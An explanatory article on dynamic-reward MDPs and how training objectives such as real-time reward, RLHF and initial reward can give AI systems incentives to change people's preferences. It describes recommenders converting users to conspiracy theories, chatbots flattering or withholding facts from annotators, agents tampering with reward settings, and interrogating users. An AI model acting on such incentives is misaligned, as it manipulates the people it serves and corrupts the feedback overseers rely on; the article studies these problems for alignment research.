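# Dynamic-reward MDPs: AI alignment when human reward functions can be influenced

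## A decision model in which a person's evaluations can change

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is a mathematical model of an AI system that acts for a person whose judgements can change, partly because of what the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues introduced it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) as a tool for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human preferences. Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

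The assistant cannot satisfy both requests. The case gets harder if its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, because it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating badly without guilt, and she really is satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request. The assistant could be right about what Alice wants at both times and still lack a rule for deciding which of her evaluations counts. The standard model of decision-making doesn't provide one, because it assumes that her evaluations stay the same.

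### From one reward function to many

That standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R that scores every step. A policy specifies which action the AI takes in each situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon. When alignment researchers use an MDP, R represents what the person wants and does not change over time.

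A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as what Alice has in the fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A single cognitive state is θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person moves to θ′, given the current s and θ and the action a. Influence enters the model here, since the AI's action can affect the next θ.
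- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to taking action a in state s and arriving at s′.

An ordinary MDP is the special case with a single θ. Carroll and colleagues also assume that every θ in Θ is reachable, meaning that some policy could bring it about. Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice's early reward function also scores the fast food she orders later, after her cognitive state has changed.

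θ covers everything internal to the person that affects how they evaluate an outcome: preferences, but also beliefs and emotions. It is this broad because of how the authors define a reward function. For them, a person's reward function is whatever the best available reward-learning method (a procedure that infers a scoring rule from choices, ratings or other feedback) produces when someone applies it to that person in their current cognitive state. Existing methods do not separate values from moods and errors. They may infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

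Such a method would almost certainly return two different functions if applied to the same person 80 years apart. Much shorter gaps can matter too. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models learned from people with unstable preferences made more errors, and one type of model got worse over time in three of four settings.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that Alice has a true reward function beneath her changing evaluations, and they argue that nobody could learn it even if she did. The learning method would need a correct model of how her feedback departs from what she truly wants, which earlier work showed is impossible to learn in general. Otherwise, Alice would have to be fully informed, impartial and calm when she gives feedback, an ideal condition that no real person reaches.

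Under this definition, someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten, or who changes their mind after learning a fact, can count as having a new reward function. The DR-MDP paper acknowledges that this is a strange description and leaves the boundary open, so that whatever a better method can separate out need not count as reward change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the DR-MDP and makes one such separation by giving the person's beliefs their own variable. This is probably the better model, but an AI might still raise its score by deceiving the person when beliefs sit outside θ. The designer therefore has to decide whether to score outcomes by the beliefs the person holds or by the beliefs they ought to hold.

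### Two Bobs

The paper's main worked example, Conspiracy Influence, is about as small as a DR-MDP can be. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. The outside world never changes, so it drops out of the calculation. At each step the AI either does nothing, which leaves Bob natural or returns him to it, or shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him influenced or keeps him so. The scores are:

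| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies at every step, regardless of which Bob is present. Natural Bob does not want the material even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants it to continue even if he later stops being one.

Over five steps, always doing nothing earns 50 by natural Bob's scores and −500 by influenced Bob's. Always showing the conspiracy videos earns −500 by natural Bob's scores and +500 by influenced Bob's. Mixing the two actions lowers the total each Bob could get from his preferred policy. For example, showing one video and doing nothing for the other four steps earns −60 by natural Bob's scores. Each Bob therefore has exactly one best policy, and the two policies choose different actions at every step. Carroll and colleagues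 call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reachable cognitive state.

The ambiguity arises whatever the size of the payoffs, as long as natural Bob ranks inaction higher and influenced Bob ranks it lower. The sizes matter once someone adds one Bob's scores to the other's. A critic might then say that natural Bob, if he truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, should report something far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the +100s to come. The authors answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and natural Bob could lower his again, without end. They intend the payoffs as what each Bob would plausibly report if asked, and on that reading the numbers seem reasonable enough.

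### Choosing an objective, and measuring influence

To recommend a policy in a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, someone has to choose how to score trajectories. A trajectory ξ is the full record of states, cognitive states and actions over the horizon, and an objective U(ξ) assigns each trajectory a number. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected U(ξ).

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. The total is −300 if U uses natural Bob's scores throughout, and +300 if it uses influenced Bob's. If U uses the scores of whichever Bob is present at the start of each step, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. If the AI showed him no conspiracy theories for three steps, the totals would be 30, −300 and 30, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores higher under two of the three rules. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate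 objectives and argue that some common training methods already amount to choosing one that rewards influence.

An AI's influence on a person is defined relative to the inaction policy, which always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is how the person's reward function would change under that policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, because chance may play a part. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. Under inaction, Bob stays in the natural state at every step, so a policy that shows him a conspiracy video at the start influences him.

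An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward. If even one optimal policy leaves the reward's natural evolution alone, there is no such incentive. The definition deliberately includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards the AI only for acting unpredictably. The best policy picks actions at random, which sends Bob a good deal of conspiracy material, so the objective creates an influence incentive even though Bob's opinions do not affect the score. Under earlier definitions, which require the system to gain reward through the influence, this would count as an accident. The term does not imply blame, since a good tutoring program has to change something about its pupils.

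### What "doing nothing" means

All of these definitions assume that the AI has an action that amounts to doing nothing. The modeller can stipulate one in a toy example, but it is much less clear what that action would be for a real system.

Earlier research on AI side effects faced the same difficulty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an AI driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also distinguish a world where nobody deployed the system from one where it is present but passive, since its presence alone can affect what happens. *Low impact agency* (2023) similarly distinguishes an AI that nobody turned on from one that outputs an empty string. The difference is large for a chatbot, because a lonely person without one may call a friend but may keep typing if a chatbot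 returns blank messages. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another baseline, from a proposal by Kosoy, in which the AI hands every decision back to the human.

Social media researchers have had to choose a practical baseline. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that saw posts in reverse chronological order, without personalisation. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on X, and warns that activity in one feed may affect the other by updating the platform's model of the user. Other studies have used random recommendations, a rival algorithm or no platform at all as the baseline. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Lecture II* (2024), finds algorithmic amplification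 hard to define because the idea presupposes such a baseline.

The choice of baseline can change whether a recommender counts as influencing someone. Suppose that Bob would have found the same conspiracy videos on another site without the recommender. His natural evolution then leads to influenced Bob, and a recommender that kept him away from the videos would be influencing him. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to ground in practice. They defend it as an aid to theoretical analysis, and add that designers have more reason for caution where nobody can say what inaction would be. This defense is fair within limits, but any measurement of influence still depends on how well its baseline is justified.

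### Putting θ into the state

A reader who knows MDPs may think the new formalism is unnecessary, because a state can contain anything relevant to the decision. The state could include θ, and a single reward function could depend on this enlarged state.

The problem arises at the step where Bob changes. He is natural when the step begins and influenced when it ends, but the single reward function must give the step one number. The earlier Bob's view gives −100, and the later Bob's gives +100. Always using the person's view at the start of each step is a choice of objective, the third of the three rules above, and it needs a defence like any other. If the modeller leaves the choice open, the enlarged MDP lacks a fully specified objective, as does a DR-MDP without a U(ξ).

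Once Bob is influenced, a reward function of this kind records only how influenced Bob rates the next conspiracy video. R_θ also includes how natural Bob would rate it, which may be the best evidence that something has gone wrong.

For any chosen U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal (the paper's Theorem 2). Each state in this MDP contains the entire history so far, including past cognitive states and actions. Every reward is zero until the last step, when the reward is U(ξ) for the completed history. Each trajectory earns the same total as before, so the ranking of policies cannot change. However, the state space is larger. Two actions over three steps give eight complete histories, and the number doubles with every further step. For some objectives, it is enough to include only the current θ in the state.

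So a DR-MDP with an objective poses no new kind of optimisation problem. But the construction takes U(ξ) as an input. Bob's three-step trajectory ends with a reward of −300, +300 or +100, depending on the designer's rule, and each version is a valid MDP. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. The DR-MDP adds a way to represent the disagreement before someone chooses a rule to settle it.

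### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics of a situation may not show which objective is right, and illustrate this with an example called AI Personal Trainer. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she assigns a reward of +10 to inaction and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she assigns −100 to inaction and +100 to a nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she will not want it then.

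Apart from the names, this case is the same as Bob's, with the same transitions and payoffs. Yet many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would also want it to get Diana off the couch. If both reactions are correct, a rule based only on transitions and payoffs must get at least one case wrong, because it has to treat the two alike.

The argument depends on this pair of verdicts, which the authors adopt for the sake of argument. They are unsure about Diana's case because nudging her could be paternalistic, and when they score the policies, they give nudging a question mark and rate inaction as roughly acceptable. Anyone who thinks the trainer should leave her alone can apply the same rule to both cases. Still, the argument needs only one pair of situations with matching numbers and opposite right answers, and it would be surprising if none existed.

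The paper also slightly overstates the result. It describes a combined problem that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and claims that any U(ξ) must then produce the wrong behaviour in one of them. But a trajectory lists the cognitive states, so the definition of U lets a designer write one rule for "influenced" and another for "energised". The paper concedes nearby that ad hoc objectives easily handle such simple examples. The claim therefore holds only for general rules, which do not depend on what the labels mean.

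A more serious reply is that the specification is incomplete. If Bob's and Diana's cases differ morally, a good model should include the fact that makes them differ. Perhaps Diana has long wanted to be fit, while Bob never wanted to believe in conspiracies. The original model can represent a person's view about being influenced only indirectly, through scores for actions, which Carroll and colleagues list among its limitations.

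Kanwal and Tran supply part of what is missing. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and add meta-preferences, which limit how a system may change a person. One meta-preference requires that the person, as they are at the end, not regret what happened. This doesn't distinguish the two cases, because influenced Bob is as pleased with his outcome as energised Diana is with hers. Another limits conflict between the layers. This might distinguish them, because tired Diana's wish to rest conflicts with her commitment to fitness, while natural Bob has no comparable conflict. But somebody must first decide which layers to record, how to measure conflict between them and how much of it to allow.

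The reply therefore succeeds against the strongest reading of the argument, that no formal description could ever settle such cases, but the practical problem remains. Carroll and colleagues expect that real reward-learning methods will often return the same or similar numbers for situations that deserve different treatment, because eliciting every morally relevant fact is so hard. Even perfect knowledge of each reward function might not help if the scores of one self share no common scale with those of another. With two toy examples, a designer can look at the stories and choose an objective by hand. But a social media feed influences its users towards hobbies, holiday destinations and political parties whatever it shows them, and its designer has to pick one rule for cases nobody has looked at yet.

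## How current training methods and planning horizons can reward influence

The designer of a social media feed usually chooses an objective without noticing. Every click or rating comes from a person in a particular cognitive state, so how a company collects and combines this feedback determines whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues identified the objective that each of several common training methods most resembles.

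### Scoring each step as it happens

Real-time reward scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

The idea is attractive because the person living through a moment seems to be the right judge of it.

Some recommenders learn by reinforcement learning (RL), a method that finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is usually engagement, such as a click, which reflects the user's tastes when the item appears. Training on logs of past engagement, or on simulated users built from those logs, therefore approximates real-time reward. The system has to learn how users respond over time, including how their tastes shift, and it gains as much from changing users so that they click more as from showing them what they already like.

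A chatbot would have the same objective if its developer collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and trained it to maximise the total over a conversation. Carroll and colleagues did not know of developers commonly doing this, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reported growing interest in training directly on users' feedback.

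In Bob's case, doing nothing earns 10 at every step, or 10H over a horizon of H steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step, while he still has his natural reward function, and +100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Horizon H | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
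| 10 | 100 | 800 |

In Bob's case, influence is optimal when the horizon H is at least 3. An appendix table in the DR-MDP paper lists it as optimal at every horizon, but this is a mistake, as it contradicts both the arithmetic and the paper's main text.

### Comparing one self's scores with another's

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result, arguing that if influenced Bob really values each video at 100, a long run of videos outweighs one bad step at the start.

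Carroll and colleagues reply that this relies on two contested assumptions. The first is that the value of a period of life is the sum of the values of its moments, which they grant for the sake of analysis because all the objectives they compare use sums. The second is that natural Bob's −100 and influenced Bob's +100 are on the same scale. Even if such a scale exists, the learned reward functions would have to be accurate enough to place both Bobs on it.

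Another example makes the problem clearer because the two selves agree. A person's original self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while their changed self assigns 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Influence puts the person in the changed state, and inaction returns them to the original one. Both selves want the AI to do nothing at every step, so there is no normative ambiguity.

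Over three steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 in real-time reward. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence, although each self, scoring all three steps with its own reward function, rates this policy 10 points below inaction.

The changed self's scores are the original self's scores plus 20. The extra 20 creates the whole incentive, though it doesn't affect which action either self prefers. A method that learns only from the actions a person chooses in each cognitive state cannot determine such a constant, so the incentive could be an accident of how someone scaled the numbers.

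The defender might answer that the extra 20 is real, because the changed self is happier whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues take this possibility seriously but would respect the judgement both selves share. Their answer is convincing when the scores are clicks or ratings, since someone who clicks more is not necessarily happier.

Letting natural Bob exaggerate his objection, which Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting, does not help either, since influenced Bob could do the same. To prevent influence over H steps, natural Bob would have to score the first video below −(90H − 100), which is −170 for three steps and −8,900 for a hundred. He should not need to exaggerate, since he already gives −100 to every later video, but those scores do not count toward real-time reward once he has changed.

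### Scoring everything afterwards, or only the next step

Final reward scores the entire trajectory by the reward function the person has at the end:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Evaluating an experience in hindsight is a natural choice because people often understand it better afterward. It also gives the AI more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because their earlier objections never count. If H = 1, a single video turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then gives the video a reward of 100. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays natural and gives inaction a reward of 10. Influence has no initial loss to recover, so it earns more reward even at the shortest horizon.

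Myopic reward is real-time reward with a horizon of one. At each step, the AI maximises R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and ignores all later steps. A myopic AI would leave natural Bob alone, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, most recommenders were myopic and chose items by the engagement they were likely to get.

### Where RLHF fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People judge the chatbot's responses, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then they train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The objective this resembles depends on what people rate and on what counts as a step:

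| What people rate | What training maximises | What counts as a step | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply, during their own conversation | Total score over the conversation | A turn | Real-time reward |
| The whole conversation, at the end | Score for the conversation | A turn | Final reward |
| A single reply (standard RLHF) | Score for that reply | A token | Final reward |
| A single reply (standard RLHF) | Score for that reply | A turn | Myopic reward |

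A chatbot writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, the annotator judges the reply only after the last step, when the text may already have changed their mood or beliefs. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation stretches the idea of preference change. It also assumes that annotators are in the same cognitive state at the start of every reply.

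If the whole reply is one step, standard RLHF ignores the rest of the conversation and looks myopic. However, Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the rating reflects the annotator's reward function before or after they read the reply. If it reflects the reward function after reading, the objective is final reward with H = 1, and converting Bob earns 100 instead of −100. A short horizon therefore doesn't stop a reply from influencing the judgement used to rate it.

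In the single-turn training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the model writes one response to a conversation from a dataset, and the reward model scores it. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, contends that such updates favour whatever seems supportive in the moment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) claims that existing RL methods for language models consider only immediate preferences. That claim is too strong for single conversations, because *Evolving Penalties* also includes a multi-turn experiment in which the model talked to a simulated user and its reward was the average score of its replies. The model still found ways to game the reward model, some of which had also appeared in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one reply. But one conversation is short compared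 with the months over which a person's preferences might change.

The mapping from training methods to objectives also depends on three idealised assumptions:

- The information available to the system reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
- People in the same cognitive state change in the same ways.
- Training covers the range of people and situations that the system will meet in use.

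Under these conditions, a reward model that does not explicitly include θ still behaves as if it did. The assumption about information is fairly plausible for a recommender with years of a user's history, but much less plausible for RLHF, where the annotator is often a stranger reading someone else's conversation. In that case, training directly rewards influence on the annotator. Whether the chatbot will influence its users in the same way is a separate question.

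If the assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in different moods and may not match anyone's evaluation. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to create influence incentives too, and regard their mapping as a favourable interpretation of current methods. This is a reasonable judgement about likely behaviour, but they have not proved it.

### What a longer horizon changes

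Earlier researchers disagreed about planning horizons. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to prevent them from influencing people's reward functions. Others found cases where influence was optimal even over a single step, or where a longer horizon removed the incentive to influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to change someone's mind, a system that trains on 10-step episodes can never carry out the plan, so it cannot learn that the plan works. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to produce a net gain in reward. The AI can convert Bob in one step, but under real-time reward it takes three steps before doing so increases total reward. But a longer horizon can also make some kinds of influence less attractive, because it includes drawbacks that appear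 only later.

The paper's Clickbait example shows how influence can reduce later rewards. A recommender shows a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait attracts more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user assigns a reward of 3 to clickbait and 2 to news, while a disillusioned user assigns 0 to clickbait and 1 to news and never regains trust. With H = 1, clickbait gives the higher reward, 3 compared with 2. Over five steps, showing clickbait first and news afterwards gives 3 + 4 = 7, while showing news throughout gives 10.

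The best five-step policy shows news four times and then clickbait, for a total of 11, because the resulting loss would come only after the fifth step. A recommender that looks at least two steps ahead and replans after every item never reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps showing news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that the same change could let a recommender find slower strategies, such as making users addicted, that a myopic one would never find. Their example is hypothetical, and they leave open whether real recommenders behave this way. *Long-term Measurements* suggests turning long-run measures of users, such as the loss of cognitive skills, into training rewards or constraints, which could make training account for some delayed harms. But if developers add these measures to an objective that still rewards engagement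 over a long period, the system also has more time to gain reward from any influence they fail to measure.

### When influence must eventually pay

Theorem 1 in the DR-MDP paper gives a sufficient condition for real-time reward to create an influence incentive. It covers a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states. The person starts in the original state, and a particular action in some reachable situation moves them to the other, from which they can never return. Let r̄ be the long-run average real-time reward per step. The condition is

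r̄(some policy, after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε,

where ε is a positive number. If it holds, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The theorem takes for granted that inaction never causes the change.

The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that keeps growing. In a finite, deterministic model, any policy that picks its action from the current situation alone eventually repeats a cycle, so it has a well-defined average reward. Reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. The influencing policy then gains more than ε per step on average, which outweighs any fixed loss over a long enough horizon. The printed proof treats the set of policies that avoid the change as finite, which leaves out policies that depend on the time remaining.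 The result still holds because those policies can beat the best cycle by only a fixed amount in total.

Bob's case doesn't strictly qualify, because inaction returns him to his natural state. If he could never return, the averages would be 100 per step after the change and 10 without it. The total advantage of influence would be 90H − 200, which is positive when H is at least 3, as before.

Carroll and colleagues call the theorem's conditions weak, but a model with two cognitive states, deterministic transitions and no return to the first state is quite restrictive, since real users can go back to their old views. Still, a recommender rewarded for clicks probably meets the condition on average reward easily, because almost anyone could become someone who clicks more.

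When the theorem's condition does not hold, influence can be optimal only at medium horizons. In an appendix example, the first action commits the AI to either doing nothing or influencing the person at every step. The person initially gives inaction a reward of 1 and influence a reward of −10. It takes two acts of influence to change the person, who then gives each further act a reward of 11 − s, where s is the number of steps already taken. This reward falls with each step and eventually becomes negative.

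Inaction earns H in total. For H of at least 2, influence earns −½H² + 11½H − 41.

| Horizon H | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a planning horizon of one step (H = 1), the AI cannot influence the person. Influence becomes possible at H = 2, optimal at H = 6, and suboptimal again from H = 16. A developer who checked only H = 4 and H = 20 would therefore miss the incentive that exists from H = 6 to H = 15. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one, although they consider such repeated switching very unlikely in practice.

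### How retraining can lengthen a short horizon

Many companies still use recommenders without RL. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a method for switching to RL, describes the switch as costly and risky for an existing industrial system. But a recommender that picks one item at a time can still have a long-horizon policy if it relies on a long-term metric. In 2016, for example, YouTube used predicted watch time over a whole session.

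A model predicts the long-term metric for each item the system could show, and the recommender picks the item with the highest prediction. The company records what users do, retrains the model on the new data, deploys it, and repeats the process. In RL terms, retraining the model evaluates the current policy, and picking the item with the highest prediction improves it. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard RL procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that is best for the long-term metric.

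Suppose the recommender serves users like Bob in three-step sessions, and the metric is the total real-time reward for the rest of the session. At first, the recommender almost always does nothing, but its logs include a few random trials of each action and some users who arrive already influenced.

From these logs, the model learns that showing natural Bob a conspiracy video at the start leads to a total reward of −190. He gives −100 to the video, −100 to the inaction that follows, and 10 to the last step, when he is natural again. Inaction throughout leads to 30, so the recommender doesn't show him the video. But for users who are already influenced, the model learns that another video scores higher than stopping, so after the first retraining the recommender keeps showing them videos.

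This changes the data for the next round. A first video now leads to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than 30. After the second retraining, the recommender starts turning natural users into conspiracy theorists. It still compares predictions only for the next item, but those predictions now include the later reward from having changed the user.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how a task can contain an incentive to change users that stays hidden from a myopic learner, because the learner doesn't account for how its actions affect the users it will meet later. Carroll and colleagues point out that details of the training set-up may accidentally reveal the incentive to the learner. Good behaviour doesn't show that the incentive is absent, since the learner may lack the capacity or training to act on it.

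*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a current system to which the argument may apply. Pinterest has deployed labels that reward deeper engagement within a session and the adoption of uses of the site beyond a user's established interests. In online experiments, these rewards improved engagement and retention. The label for new uses directly rewards a change in what people do on the site, although they may well welcome that change. If Pinterest repeatedly retrains its predictors on data from its latest recommender, the effective horizon could approach the horizon of its longest-term metric.

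Real systems differ from the idealised loop because long-term outcomes are hard to predict, users and content change between rounds of training, and companies filter and rerank recommendations, often to add variety. Carroll and colleagues knew of no study measuring how much these factors limit a recommender's ability to influence people. They show that a recommender can learn long-term influence without explicit planning, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

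## Eight candidate objectives and what each one gives up

Real-time, final and myopic reward can each favour harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues compare them with five other objectives, using Bob, Diana, the clickbait recommender and a new case, the Writer's Curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the Writer's Curse, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

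The table shows what the AI does under each objective if Bob starts out natural, Derek ambitious, the recommender's user trusting and Diana tired. Privileged reward relies on one fixed evaluator, so its row gives the result for each possible evaluator.

| Objective | Conspiracy Influence (Bob) | Writer's Curse (Derek) | Clickbait | Personal Trainer (Diana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges her |
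| Final | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages him, then stops at the last step | Shows news | Nudges her |
| Initial | Does nothing | Encourages him | Shows clickbait | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts | Does nothing | Encourages him | Shows clickbait | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Does nothing | Does nothing | Shows news | Does nothing |
| Myopic | Does nothing | Encourages him | Shows clickbait, then news once the user is disillusioned | Does nothing |
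| Privileged | Does nothing (natural Bob) or shows conspiracy theories (influenced Bob) | Encourages him (ambitious Derek) or does nothing (unhappy Derek) | Shows clickbait (trusting user) or news (disillusioned user) | Does nothing (tired Diana) or nudges her (energised Diana) |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Does nothing | Shows news | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues label conspiracy theories, encouragement for Derek and regular clickbait as bad, and are unsure about nudging Diana. They expect some readers to disagree with these judgements. Derek's case is the most debatable, because he would be pursuing his greatest ambition and never expected it to make him happy.

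Apart from privileged reward with a well-chosen evaluator, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every result that the authors label bad. Both do so by choosing inaction in all four cases. (News counts as inaction in the clickbait case, because the authors expect a simple recommender based on upvotes to show it by default.)

### Initial reward and lock-in

Initial reward scores every step by the reward function the person has at the start:

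U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This objective looks safe because nothing the AI does can change the reward function. It also resembles training on a fixed reward model of a person's initial wishes. Suppose a developer learns Charlie's current preferences and uses them to train a therapy chatbot in long simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

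This is an example of reward lock-in, a term Carroll and colleagues adapt from debates about societies getting stuck with one set of values. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial reward objective favours showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If he lost interest by chance, the AI would ignore his new wishes and convert him back. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob, once influenced, would ask for more conspiracy theories.

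An AI can also lock in someone's current preferences by getting in their way. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which people come to enjoy whichever job they do. One player initially cares only about delivering plates of soup. While crossing the kitchen, she could carry an onion to a pot with almost no extra effort, which would help the team's score. But delivering even one onion would make her like the two jobs equally, and she would then deliver fewer plates. A robot partner that maximises her initial reward would therefore block her from delivering the onion.

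### Why influence remains as a side effect

Initial reward has a precedent in research on reward tampering, where an AI interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also change the reward function's settings itself.

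An ordinary RL agent switches on the reward for both objects and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user, because it would stop collecting rocks once corrected. But if the agent plans as though its current reward function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. Carroll and colleagues match this last design to the initial reward objective.

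The result depends on what Everitt and colleagues call privacy, the assumption that the reward function cannot directly affect the outside world. This is rarely true of a person's reward function, though it may be true of a number in a computer program. For example, the Overcooked player's tastes determine what she does next, so the robot has a reason to control them even though only her initial tastes count.

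An AI can also influence a person when doing so brings it no benefit. The trusting user rates clickbait above news, so a recommender that maximises initial reward keeps showing clickbait. This disillusions the user, although the disillusionment adds nothing to the recommender's score. Some researchers accept such side effects because they expect them to be less harmful than deliberate influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) stated this assumption formally and then showed that it failed in their own simulated recommender.

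In Derek's case, the side effect moves him away from the cognitive state whose wishes the AI serves. Suppose ambitious Derek gives +10 to each step he lives as a poet, unhappy Derek gives it −10, and both give 0 to ordinary life. One step of encouragement makes him a poet, and he returns to his old life and ambition when the encouragement stops. Over five steps, constant encouragement earns 40 in initial reward but −40 in real-time reward, while inaction earns 0 on both. With a longer horizon, Derek's dissatisfaction can grow without limit while the AI's score keeps rising.

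The AI could instead replan at every step, using the reward function Derek has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may correspond to Parfit's present-aim theory, the view that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. The AI would stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy, but his ambition would then return and the AI would start again. Everitt and colleagues describe the same kind of inconsistency in an agent that moves rocks into the goal area and later clears them out to make room for diamonds.

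### Natural shifts, constrained and privileged reward

Natural shifts reward tries to avoid lock-in by using the reward functions the person would have had without the AI:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy habits without the AI, natural shifts reward changes its scoring at the point when he would have outgrown them. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so natural shifts reward treats him exactly as initial reward does. It also cannot give weight to improvements in judgement that would happen only with the AI's help.

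The probabilities cause a further problem. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Bob's friends would have converted him by some step anyway. A conspiracy video at that step then scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, while inaction scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The AI shows the video, even if Bob is still natural and would probably have stayed that way. It switches from inaction to the video when the probability passes about 35%, a threshold that depends on putting both Bobs' scores on one scale.

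Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design, in which the agent maximises the reward function it would have received if a fixed, safe policy had been acting. Under their assumptions, this removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the user's corrections. But the agent may still have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could do so by forceful interrogation.

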